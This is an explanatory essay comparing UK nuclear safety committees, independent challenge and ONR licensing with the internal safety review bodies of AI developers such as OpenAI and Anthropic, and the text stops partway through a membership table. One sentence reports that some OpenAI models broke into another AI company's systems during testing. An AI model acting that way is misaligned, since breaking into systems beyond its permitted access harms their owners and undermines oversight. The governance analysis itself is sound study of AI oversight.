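# Nuclear safety committees and independent assessment as models for AI developers' internal safety review

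## How a UK nuclear operator has its safety decisions challenged

A company that runs a nuclear site in the United Kingdom decides how to keep the site safe, and it must arrange for people who had no part in those decisions to question them. Some of these people sit on a nuclear safety committee, a panel of company staff and outsiders that advises the company's leadership. Others work for the company full time, checking their colleagues' safety arguments or inspecting the plant, and answer to a director who does not run the plant. The external regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a state body that has licensed nuclear sites in Great Britain since 2014.

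Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor, or several other kinds of plant such as fuel factories and spent fuel stores, without a site licence. ONR grants each licence to one named company, the licensee, for one defined site. EDF Energy holds the licence for the Sizewell B power station, and Sellafield Ltd holds the one for Sellafield. According to ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a licensee cannot transfer its licence, so a new operator has to apply for its own and show that it has the people and the organisation to run the site.

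Every licence comes with conditions, normally the same 36, which are listed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Many of them require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something, such as training, emergencies or changes to the plant. The licensee works out what is adequate for its site, and ONR judges the result. The conditions also allow ONR to make a licensee wait for ONR's consent before moving from one stage of a job to the next, and to order a plant to shut down. A licensee that fails to comply commits an offence, according to *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), ONR's guide to using these powers.

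A licensee and its internal and external critics argue mostly about the safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, which replaced two older guides in 2026, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe at a given stage of its life, from design to decommissioning. A safety case can cover a whole site or a single modification. It must show that the licensee has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, the general standard of British safety law, and identify the limits within which staff must keep the plant.

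The licensee owns the safety case, even where contractors did much of the analysis. ONR's legal reason is that the licensee must meet the licence conditions and, like any employer, protect its workers and the public. Ownership also matters in practice because the people who run the plant are the main users of the safety case, and they cannot keep a reactor within limits whose basis they do not understand. A licensee may therefore buy in expertise or borrow it from a parent company, but ONR expects it to keep enough of its own to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. The 1965 Act also makes operators strictly liable for injury and damage from a nuclear occurrence, up to set limits, and requires them to have cover.

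A licensee that owns its safety case can still end up writing it mainly to satisfy the regulator. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) describes a 2025 report by a government-commissioned taskforce, which said safety cases had become long, technical and complex. The government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, including one to create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, whose role in licensing is still unclear. ONR's new guidance on safety cases is part of the response. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026) says the regulator wants them to be working documents again, rather than texts that companies produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. The reform may well change who reviews a company's decisions from outside and how cautious they are, but the licensee remains responsible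 for the safety case.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the company that earns money from running the reactor also argues that it is safe to run. ONR samples and inspects, but the licensee is still responsible for finding its own mistakes. *LC22*, ONR's guide for inspectors on the licence condition covering plant modifications, says that poor internal challenge and advice have contributed to major accidents. ONR therefore wants arrangements for internal challenge in place early. A company applying for a licence must already have worked out its arrangements for eight "building block" conditions, including the one on the nuclear safety committee, even though nothing may have been built on the site yet.

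### Advice, challenge and regulation

Using "safety review" for activities that ONR deliberately keeps separate causes much confusion about nuclear practice. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) sets out the distinctions, and inspectors use it to judge how a licensee organises its safety advice and independent challenge.

Advice is help from competent people with getting a decision right. For example, a radiation specialist in the maintenance department might tell its manager how to plan a job, or an expert in human error might comment on a new control panel. ONR has no objection to advisers having a stake in the activity or even being responsible for it. Good advice reduces the number of bad proposals that reach the people whose job is to find fault with them.

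To challenge, in ONR's definition, is to "question and require explanation and/or justification" for a decision that could affect nuclear safety. Independent challenge is the formal version, carried out by people the licensee has appointed for the purpose. They must have no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the idea. The last requirement is the easiest to fail by accident, because an experienced engineer who suggests a fix in a design meeting can no longer give independent challenge on that design. ONR allows challengers to hold other jobs, but while challenging they must report to somebody who is not responsible for delivering the result. It also wants them to duplicate checks that other people have already made, which nuclear engineers regard as redundancy, the same principle as installing a second pump beside the first.

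Much of this challenge comes from a standing team inside the company, the internal regulator, which companies give various names, such as "independent oversight" or "independent nuclear assurance". Its staff inspect, audit, investigate incidents and write formal letters of concern to managers. ONR expects them to face no restrictions on what they may examine in the interests of safety, and to have a direct line to the most senior safety director and through that person to the board. *Independent Oversight* (2024), a good-practice guide by the Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior executives from across the UK industry, says that members of the team should be able to go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything they need to. If they cannot settle a serious concern through the normal channels, they should be able to take it to the chief executive or a named board member. The guide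 also says, in line with ONR's test of independence, that the team may give advice but must not become part of the process it oversees, and that a member who recently helped to make a decision should hand its scrutiny to someone else.

ONR is the only one of these reviewers outside the licensee, and the only one whose refusals have legal force. It acknowledges that it benefits from the others, because the more confidence it has in a licensee's internal challenge, the more it can focus its own inspections where they are needed.

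Licence Condition 13 requires every licensee to have a nuclear safety committee and regulates it closely, but no condition mentions an internal regulator. Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for "the production and assessment of safety cases", and ONR considers that a licensee will need an appropriate level of independent challenge to show that its arrangements are adequate. It would "ordinarily expect" an internal regulator or another function with similar capabilities. These expectations appear in guides that ONR writes for its inspectors, and it warns licensees not to read them as a prescriptive set of legal requirements. In practice, a licensee that had no such function would have to justify that thoroughly, but anyone copying the model should know which parts are based on a licence condition and which on the regulator's expectations.

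### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a licensee wants to replace the pumps that cool a reactor after it shuts down. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that loses cooling can be badly damaged even when it is off. The new pumps have electronic controls that the old ones lacked, and the licensee intends to fit them one at a time during a planned outage. Licensees grade changes by the harm they could do if badly conceived or carried out, and this one goes in the most serious grade.

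The pumps are imaginary. The stages come from ONR's guides on modifications, challenge and permissions.

1. An engineer on the project team writes a revised safety case, covering the faults the new pumps must cope with and the hazards of fitting them. Plant operators contribute, since they will have to work within the limits it sets.
2. Colleagues in the same line of management check the calculations, and the design authority, the in-house group that keeps the knowledge of how the plant is meant to work, confirms that the change fits the rest of the design. The result is a verified safety case that the responsible manager is willing to put forward.
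3. Assessors who wrote none of it carry out the independent nuclear safety assessment. They produce a written judgement on whether the evidence supports the claims.
4. The nuclear safety committee considers the safety case at a formal meeting and questions the people presenting it. Its product is advice, which goes into the minutes.
5. Senior managers, or the board, take the assessment and the advice into account and decide whether to go ahead. They record the decision and tell the committee's chair what they have done with its advice.
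6. The work plan contains hold points, stages that the work may not pass until a named person or body has agreed. Before the new pumps go into service, the internal regulator looks at the finished work and states in writing whether it agrees.
7. ONR receives the submission after the company has finished its own review, and its inspectors assess it. If they are satisfied, ONR issues a formal letter, called a licence instrument, that releases any hold point ONR has set.

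The final steps are less orderly than a numbered list suggests. For a change of this grade, ONR would normally give permission before work on the pumps starts, but the internal regulator may need to agree several times as the work proceeds, perhaps when the first old pump is removed and again before the reactor restarts. ONR can also add its own hold points. A minor change would skip most of the later stages, and many minor changes never go to the committee or ONR.

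Before ONR's inspectors begin formal work on a safety case, ONR tells them to check that it has been through the licensee's whole internal process and that the licensee has responded to any advice it received. When time is short, an inspector may read a mature draft to get familiar with the subject, but should not formally engage with it or give feedback on it. ONR is concerned that early comments would compromise its independence and interfere with the licensee's internal review. An internal assessor who knows that the regulator has read the draft and seemed content has less reason to challenge it. ONR typically advises licensees to allow about three months for its own work after the internal process is complete.

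An internal body comes closest to having a veto at a hold point, though the sources describe its power there slightly differently. ONR looks for arrangements that require the internal regulator to agree before a significant step, such as returning a plant to service, can go ahead. The Safety Directors Forum calls this agreement "concurrence" and describes it more softly. In its account, the internal regulator forms an objective view on whether it can support the decision, and the manager takes that view into account but "remains ultimately responsible for the decision". The two accounts are compatible if they mean that the manager needs the internal regulator's agreement but is still responsible for the decision after getting it. If the manager wants to go ahead and the internal regulator does not agree, the next step depends on the company's own escalation procedures.

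### Why the committee does not approve anything

The nuclear safety committee advises the licensee on the safety case but does not sign it off. In its March 2026 guidance on condition 13, ONR writes that the committee "should not be required to agree, endorse or approve matters". The committee may recommend that the licensee approve a submission, or advise that it is inadequate and recommend that management reject it. If members think the new pump controls have had too little testing, they include that in their advice, and managers must then decide what to do.

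The committee leaves detailed examination of the safety case to the independent assessors and the decisions to managers. It should have no direct responsibility for the independent assessment or for any other checking or peer review of submissions, which ONR treats as separate from the committee's contribution to "leadership and management for safety".

ONR gives two reasons for this. The first is that executive decisions belong to senior management, overseen by the board, and the committee has no executive function. If it could approve the pumps, it would take over part of a decision that the licensing regime deliberately leaves with the people running the plant. The second is that a requirement to approve could undermine the committee's purely advisory role. ONR does not explain how, but an example shows one way it could happen. If the committee approved the pumps in March and one failed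 in October, its members would have to advise on a problem in a decision they had made themselves, which ONR's test of independence rules out for anyone giving formal challenge. Managers could also cite the committee's approval in their own defence.

Keeping the committee out of the assessment also leaves it time for the broader review ONR wants. The committee should look at everything the licensee does that might affect safety, such as staffing plans, outsourcing, safety culture and the combined effect of several reorganisations at once. No single safety case would reveal that a site has lost a third of its experienced maintenance staff in two years, and a committee that spent its meetings rechecking pump calculations would be badly placed to notice.

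A licensee cannot decide on its own to turn its committee into an approval board. Under condition 13, ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference before the committee exists, and must approve any later change to them. ONR also tells inspectors to confirm that the terms do not require the committee to agree, endorse or approve anything. This restriction applies both to managers who want a second signature and to committee members who want more power.

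ONR's 2026 guidance, which is later and more specific than its 2023 guide to permissions, makes clear that the nuclear safety committee does not sanction a licensee's submissions. Outsiders could understandably think it does, because the 2023 guide gives the committee as an example of a licensee's "highest governance committee" and says that a submission should come to the regulator once the "final internal governance committee" has sanctioned it.

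A nuclear safety committee cannot veto a proposal, but managers are deterred from ignoring its advice, mainly because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also sees it. ONR receives the record of every meeting, the licensee must tell ONR when it intends to reject advice, and inspectors consider the advice when deciding whether to grant permission. A manager who overrides the committee will therefore have to defend that choice to the only body with the legal power to stop the work. Without ONR, the committee could rely only on persuasion.

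Even with ONR's oversight, the committees' effectiveness is less well documented than the rules they follow. ONR concedes that an inspector can find a licensee's arrangements in good order without learning whether the committee is effective, and its guidance gives no figures on how often a committee changes a manager's mind. It is also unclear why a power to approve would compromise the committee but not the internal regulator, whose agreement ONR wants at hold points. A partial answer is that the internal regulator often judges something narrower, such as whether finished work is ready for service, though the Safety Directors Forum also mentions concurrence on the approval of a safety case. Nuclear practice supports keeping the power to hold up a decision away from the advisory committee, but not a general rule denying it to all internal reviewers.

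AI developers build their systems, argue that the systems are safe enough to release, and decide whether to release them. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee such decisions, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. Nuclear operators are in a similar position and have spent decades working out who in the company should advise, who should check and who should decide, so people designing or judging the AI developers' bodies have started to look at them.

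## Which bodies at AI developers do which part of the job

Fitting the new cooling pumps involved six jobs, from writing the safety case to enforcing the rules from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic have people doing most of these jobs when they release a new model, but they group the jobs differently. A body that resembles a nuclear safety committee may instead be doing the work of the assessors or the board.

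OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a safety case is a pair of reports. The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. The Safeguards Report covers how the model could cause severe harm, what protections OpenAI has planned, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and a footnote in it points to similar reports in Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

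| Job | UK nuclear operator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the safety case | Project engineers, with plant operators | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards |
| Check it | Independent assessors who wrote none of it | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | Experts inside and outside the company, who comment on the reports |
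| Advise | Nuclear safety committee | Safety Advisory Group | Long-Term Benefit Trust, in general terms |
| Decide | Senior managers or the board | Chief executive, or someone designated instead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Oversee the decision | The board, informed by the internal regulator | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The board, most of whose seats the Trust fills |
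| Enforce from outside | ONR | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; California and EU law on AI | California and EU law on AI |

Anthropic's entries for writing, checking and deciding follow the May 2025 version of the RSP, which the company has since rewritten.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its safety committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, begins its work before there is a finished model to review. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a particular capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The SAG also decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when this is unclear.

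The SAG uses the test results to judge whether the model has reached a capability level that calls for extra safeguards. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. It then considers the Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

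All of these recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The framework describes the contents of the reports that the SAG reviews but doesn't name the team responsible for writing them. OpenAI has had a preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. An inspector at a nuclear site would want to know who wrote a safety case before asking whether its reviewers were independent of its writers.

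The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above all this, and its role has changed a lot in a short time. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior technical staff, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. It was to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. The committee had a lot of expertise but little independence, because Altman ran the company whose decisions it was reviewing and the other staff members led much of the relevant work. ONR would not have objected to them as advisers, but they could not have independently challenged their own teams' work.

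As a result of the 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer listed as a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would also approve a new safety and security framework with defined criteria for launching models.

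The reform also gave the SSC authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. It was unclear whether the committee could do this alone, since it was to oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman.

The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and holds 26% of its equity. The restructuring needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the state law officers who supervise charities, and they set conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal advocates who have followed the restructuring closely, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. Several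 of them concern the SSC:

- It is a committee of the Foundation's board, and it oversees safety and security at the corporation and the companies the corporation controls.
- Its chair may sit only on the Foundation's board, with a right to observe the corporation's board meetings.
- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and this includes halting the release of a model.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

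The SSC can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker notes. OpenAI writes those thresholds, so if the committee could only check whether staff had followed the framework, it could not stop a release that a weak framework allowed. Kolter has testified that the SSC formally asked for a delay twice.

Under a separate concession, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have the ordinary duty to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, which is less strict on paper.

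Outsiders still cannot tell exactly what powers the SSC has. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right, the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, or its interpretation of "safety and security". The missing contract is particularly important for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. A release that needs the SSC's approval waits until the committee agrees, as work at a nuclear site waits at a hold point, whereas a committee that can only halt releases has to notice a problem and act before the model goes out. The agreements mention both powers, and a busy part-time committee would find the power to halt much harder to use well.

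OpenAI's rules do not yet reflect the agreements. As of September 2026, the most recent Preparedness Framework dated from April 2025, and it mentions the SSC's oversight but not its power to stop a release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework after some of its models broke into another AI company's systems during testing.

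The SAG's position is legally weaker than the SSC's. Its main duties appear in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach but adopted voluntarily and can change on its own. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the commitments in that document. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy campaign, found that it leaves out several parts of the Preparedness Framework, including the passages that make the SAG responsible for judging threat models, capability levels and safeguards.

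The attorneys general come closest to being outside enforcers of OpenAI's internal arrangements. The agreements entitle them to regular meetings with the leaders of the Foundation and the corporation, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. They must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control. They can ask whether OpenAI has kept its promises about who oversees safety decisions, but none of the provisions that the advocates list requires either office to examine a model before release. ONR, by contrast, can assess the safety case for a particular pump and refuse permission to install it.

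### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic had a different worry, that ordinary shareholders would push a company's directors to put profit first. Because directors normally answer to the people who elect them, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the Trust to concern itself with long-range issues and extreme events, and to stay out of day-to-day decisions. It gave the example of ensuring that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market.

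The Trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was to gain two more seats as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the Trust. The board later expanded to seven. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority.

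The Trust lost that majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned. Five months later, it had not filled the seat, although it still had the right to elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, uses the company's certificate of incorporation to explain the effect of the vacancy. The board was split between the Trust's three remaining directors and three chosen by other stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest.

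Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its plans for the sale changed who elects the directors that the Trust does not choose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed with the US securities regulator in October, keeps the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board. It also creates a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Trust therefore fills four seats, and the founders effectively control the other three. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their company, as *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains.

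It is less clear whether the Trust can stop Anthropic from doing something. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that it can halt company decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers describe a more limited power, a right to advance notice of certain important actions. According to loops, these include handing over a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Notice gives the trustees time to object, and presumably to have their directors block the action, but that is much slower than refusing to sign off on it. Unless the unpublished agreements contain a veto, the lawyers' version seems safer to rely on.

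According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees also have a broad right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic said in a later announcement that the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. The trustees' published duties do not include assessing the safety case for a model.

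Anthropic regarded the Trust as an experiment, so it needed a way to correct mistakes without making the Trust easy to abolish. The lawyers describe three ways of changing the Trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it. This was possible only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so the route has presumably closed.
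3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders votes for the change without the trustees' consent. The necessary share of the vote increases over time.

The last of these deserves the most attention, because it allows others to overrule the body meant to restrain them. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October had no clause permitting this, and it required the Trust's own consent before anyone could convert its stock into ordinary shares. Loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the S-1, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the chief executive and the president, both co-founders, belong to the group that could remove the check on them, though they would need many of their colleagues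 to agree. By contrast, a nuclear licensee cannot change its safety committee's terms of reference without ONR's approval.

A safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board is a better match for the SSC than the Trust is. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who also holds one of the Trust's seats, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The report does not mention the committee having any power to halt a release. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus about which person or body has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

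The RSP is more specific, at least in the version that took effect in May 2025. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, after experts inside and outside the company have commented on the reports. If they decide to deploy the model, they must first send their decision and the supporting documents to the board and the Trust, but the policy does not require either body to agree.

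Under the same version, the RSO also proposes changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust, and makes sure that the company puts enough resources into carrying it out. The officer reviews major contracts, interprets the policy where its meaning is uncertain, receives reports from staff who think that the company has broken it, and tells the board about serious breaches. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in 2026, so any of these duties may have changed in the current policy.

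### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers described simpler arrangements in safety frameworks published in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates receive the assessments with a recommendation and decide whether a model can go ahead. Meta also leaves the decision to senior leaders, who can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, which is more a way to assign the work than to review it. On these descriptions, all four companies keep the decision within their own management, and an outsider would struggle to identify anyone with both the duty to challenge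 it and the power to delay it.

### How closely the AI bodies match the nuclear ones

The SAG looks most like a nuclear safety committee because it gives advice that the company's leaders can reject. But it also assesses the safety case, a job that ONR keeps away from such committees. The SAG decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is part of the independent assessors' job, and then bases its advice on its own assessment. If the SAG misreads a test result, no separate advisory committee is there to question its reading before the recommendation reaches the chief executive.

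The SAG's independence is also weak by nuclear standards. The Preparedness Framework allows the SAG to seek outside opinions but does not bar people who helped develop a model from serving as members. The group also approves the threat models on which the Safeguards Report later depends. If a nuclear operator asked a panel to approve the list of faults that new pumps must withstand, and later asked the same panel whether the safety case had missed any, the members would be reviewing their own list.

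The SAG's advice also carries less weight than a nuclear committee's if leaders ignore it. ONR is told when a licensee intends to reject its committee's advice. OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning, lets employees request a summary, and publishes its reasons for major releases, but the framework does not specifically require it to publish a recommendation that its leaders rejected. Above the chief executive, only the SSC has a clear role in noticing the disagreement and acting on it.

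The nuclear comparison can be badly misleading for OpenAI's SSC. Making the SSC purely advisory, like the nuclear committee, would remove its strongest power, which is to halt a release. If the chief executive then overruled the SAG, only the full board could still stop the release from inside the company. OpenAI also has no outside body that routinely examines each release as ONR examines major changes to a plant.

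The SSC's power is closer to that of a nuclear operator's internal regulator, but it works quite differently. An internal regulator has full-time staff who have formed their own view of the work by the time they reach a hold point. The SSC consists of part-time directors, who under the 2024 reform learn about a model from briefings by the company's leaders and from contact with its safety teams. The directors can stop a release, but they have to rely heavily on the people who want it when deciding whether to do so.

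The LTBT has no real equivalent among the nuclear bodies. It works by changing who sits on the board, which could shape the company over several years but is a clumsy way to deal with a single model. If trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic was about to release something dangerous that Friday, they could try to persuade the directors and, if that failed, replace the ones they had chosen. The new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive before Friday. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the distinction seems right. A designer who wants someone to check safety cases should not count the Trust as filling that role, even though Anthropic describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

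The RSO has some of the authority that a nuclear internal regulator has at a hold point. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive needs the RSO's agreement for the release decision, and the RSO is supposed to know the safety evidence well. But a nuclear operator would divide the RSO's remaining duties between at least two people. A safety director might write the rules and find the money to carry them out, while the internal regulator inspected the results and followed up on staff concerns.

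The RSO helps set the rules, approve releases and investigate complaints. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy would normally report it to one of the two people who approved that release. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly addresses this problem by sending complaints about the RSO's own conduct to members of the board. That helps when an employee suspects misconduct, but it helps less in the more common case where the RSO has made an honest mistake and is then asked to judge whether anything went wrong. Anthropic could have the RSO continue to approve releases but give inspections and complaints to someone else, who would report directly to the board's safety and risk committee.

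## Choosing members and giving them what they need

Separate reviewers are of little use if they do not understand the work or if they stand to gain from approving it. Licence condition 13 limits UK licensees' choice of reviewers by setting minimum numbers for the nuclear safety committee and giving ONR a say over who sits on it.

### The rules on members and meetings

ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on condition 13 reprints the condition in full. Its rules on members and meetings are short:

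- The licensee appoints at least seven members, and one or more of them must be independent of its operation.
- At least five members must be present at each meeting, including at least one independent member.
- The members' qualifications, current posts and experience, taken as a whole, must enable the committee to consider anything likely to come before it. They must also enable it to advise authoritatively and, as far as is reasonably practicable, independently.
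- The licensee sends ONR each new member's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience straight after the appointment. If ONR does not agree to the appointment, the person cannot remain a member.
- The committee may consider a matter or give advice only during a properly constituted meeting.

A meeting without an independent member does not count, so managers cannot push a difficult proposal through while all the outsiders are away. A licensee with only one independent member could not hold a valid meeting when that person was ill, which gives it a practical reason to appoint several. Internal members may send a qualified deputy if the chair agrees in advance, but deputies do not count towards the five. Inspectors look at how often deputies attend, presumably because a senior manager who always sends one is a member in name only.

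As an exception to the rule about meetings, a licensee may set up a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals. The committee must consider the procedure and ONR must approve it before anyone uses it. When using it, the licensee seeks advice from as many members as it can reach, including an independent one if possible, and takes the matter to a proper meeting at the earliest opportunity. ONR insists that licensees use the procedure only for real safety emergencies, never for operational or commercial convenience. An AI developer that copied the exception would need the same restriction, because a competitor's launch can make almost any release feel urgent.

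The competence rule applies to the committee as a whole, so no member has to understand everything. For the new cooling pumps, one member might know about electronic controls, another about reactor faults and a third about how operators make mistakes. ONR expects the mix to change as a site moves from construction to operation and eventually to decommissioning, and expects the licensee to review periodically whether the members together still have the knowledge they need. AI developers probably need to carry out these reviews more often. A committee whose members joined when the main worry was chatbots giving bad medical advice may have nobody who can assess a model that breaks into computer networks.

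ONR's power to refuse a member matters because the licensee's senior managers, whose decisions the committee questions, appoint its members after consulting the chair. AI developers have a similar problem without the outside check. Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general lists no power for either office to reject a member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At Anthropic, the existing trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

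### How ONR assessed Sizewell C's committee

Sizewell C is a nuclear power station under construction on the Suffolk coast. Its site licence came into force on 7 May 2024, and the next day the company asked ONR to approve its committee's terms of reference. It could apply so quickly because it had been running the committee in "shadow" form, outside the licensing system, since July 2019.

The company proposed ten members, including the chair and five independent members, according to ONR's *Approval of Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2025). ONR's staff read the members' CVs, found that all ten had extensive experience in the nuclear industry or its regulation, and saw no reason to object to any of them. Their February 2025 report recommended that a director sign the approval.

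Besides having the members' CVs, ONR had watched part of a shadow meeting in June 2020 and noted that "the members had clearly read and understood the material to be discussed". Two years later its inspectors interviewed several members, the outgoing and incoming chairs and the secretariat, and looked at how the company had assessed the members' competence. After that, ONR mostly monitored the committee by reading its minutes. These checks are much better evidence about the committee than a list of distinguished names, though they don't prove that it improved any decisions. An AI developer could run its own committee in shadow form for a few releases, with an outsider watching, before relying on it.

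Several of the ten members, including some of the independents, also sat on the committee for Hinkley Point C, an earlier power station project whose arrangements Sizewell C was copying. The company intended to keep at least two members on both committees so that each project could learn from the other.

The terms of reference also let directors appointed by Sizewell C's shareholders receive the committee's papers and attend as observers. ONR satisfied itself that the shareholders would not decide safety matters, so it did not think this would affect the committee's work. An AI developer should probably be more cautious, because members might speak less frankly about delaying a profitable model if an investor's representative is in the room.

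### ONR's test of independence

A committee member is not independent, in ONR's guidance, if they benefit or are likely to benefit from the licensee in any way other than through their committee fees. The guidance then deals with particular groups:

- Employees and directors of the licensee are not independent.
- Contractors and consultants to the licensee are not independent.
- Retired staff with no executive function may join, but a retired employee cannot be the only independent member.
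- People from an organisation that does work for the licensee may count as independent only if effective internal barriers separate them from that work.
- Where the licensee belongs to a group, suitably qualified people from a sister company may serve as independent members. ONR then expects a balance of membership that keeps the committee's independence genuine.

The words "likely to benefit" cover future benefits as well as present ones. An academic who earns nothing from the licensee today, but hopes to run a research project for it next year, has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The test is less strict about the fee itself, on which ONR's guidance sets no upper limit, although a member who came to depend on a generous fee might hesitate to annoy the people paying it.

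ONR also wants some internal members on the committee, chosen because they feel able to challenge their colleagues despite depending on the company for their living. A maintenance manager may know that staff routinely skip a check that looks sound on paper, while an outsider could take years to find out. All members declare possible conflicts of interest to the chair at the start of each meeting, and the minutes record them.

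### Applying the test to OpenAI's committee

A nuclear site licence names one company, so it is clear whose directors fail the test. The test is harder to apply to OpenAI because the corporation develops the models and the Foundation controls the corporation. The corporation is the natural equivalent of the licensee, but everyone on the SSC is a director of the Foundation.

When Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, Fortune (2024) listed four remaining members: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee still had four members in November 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, would join them, which makes five members if nobody has left.

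| Member | Background | Board seats | Independent if only the corporation counts? | Independent if the Foundation counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
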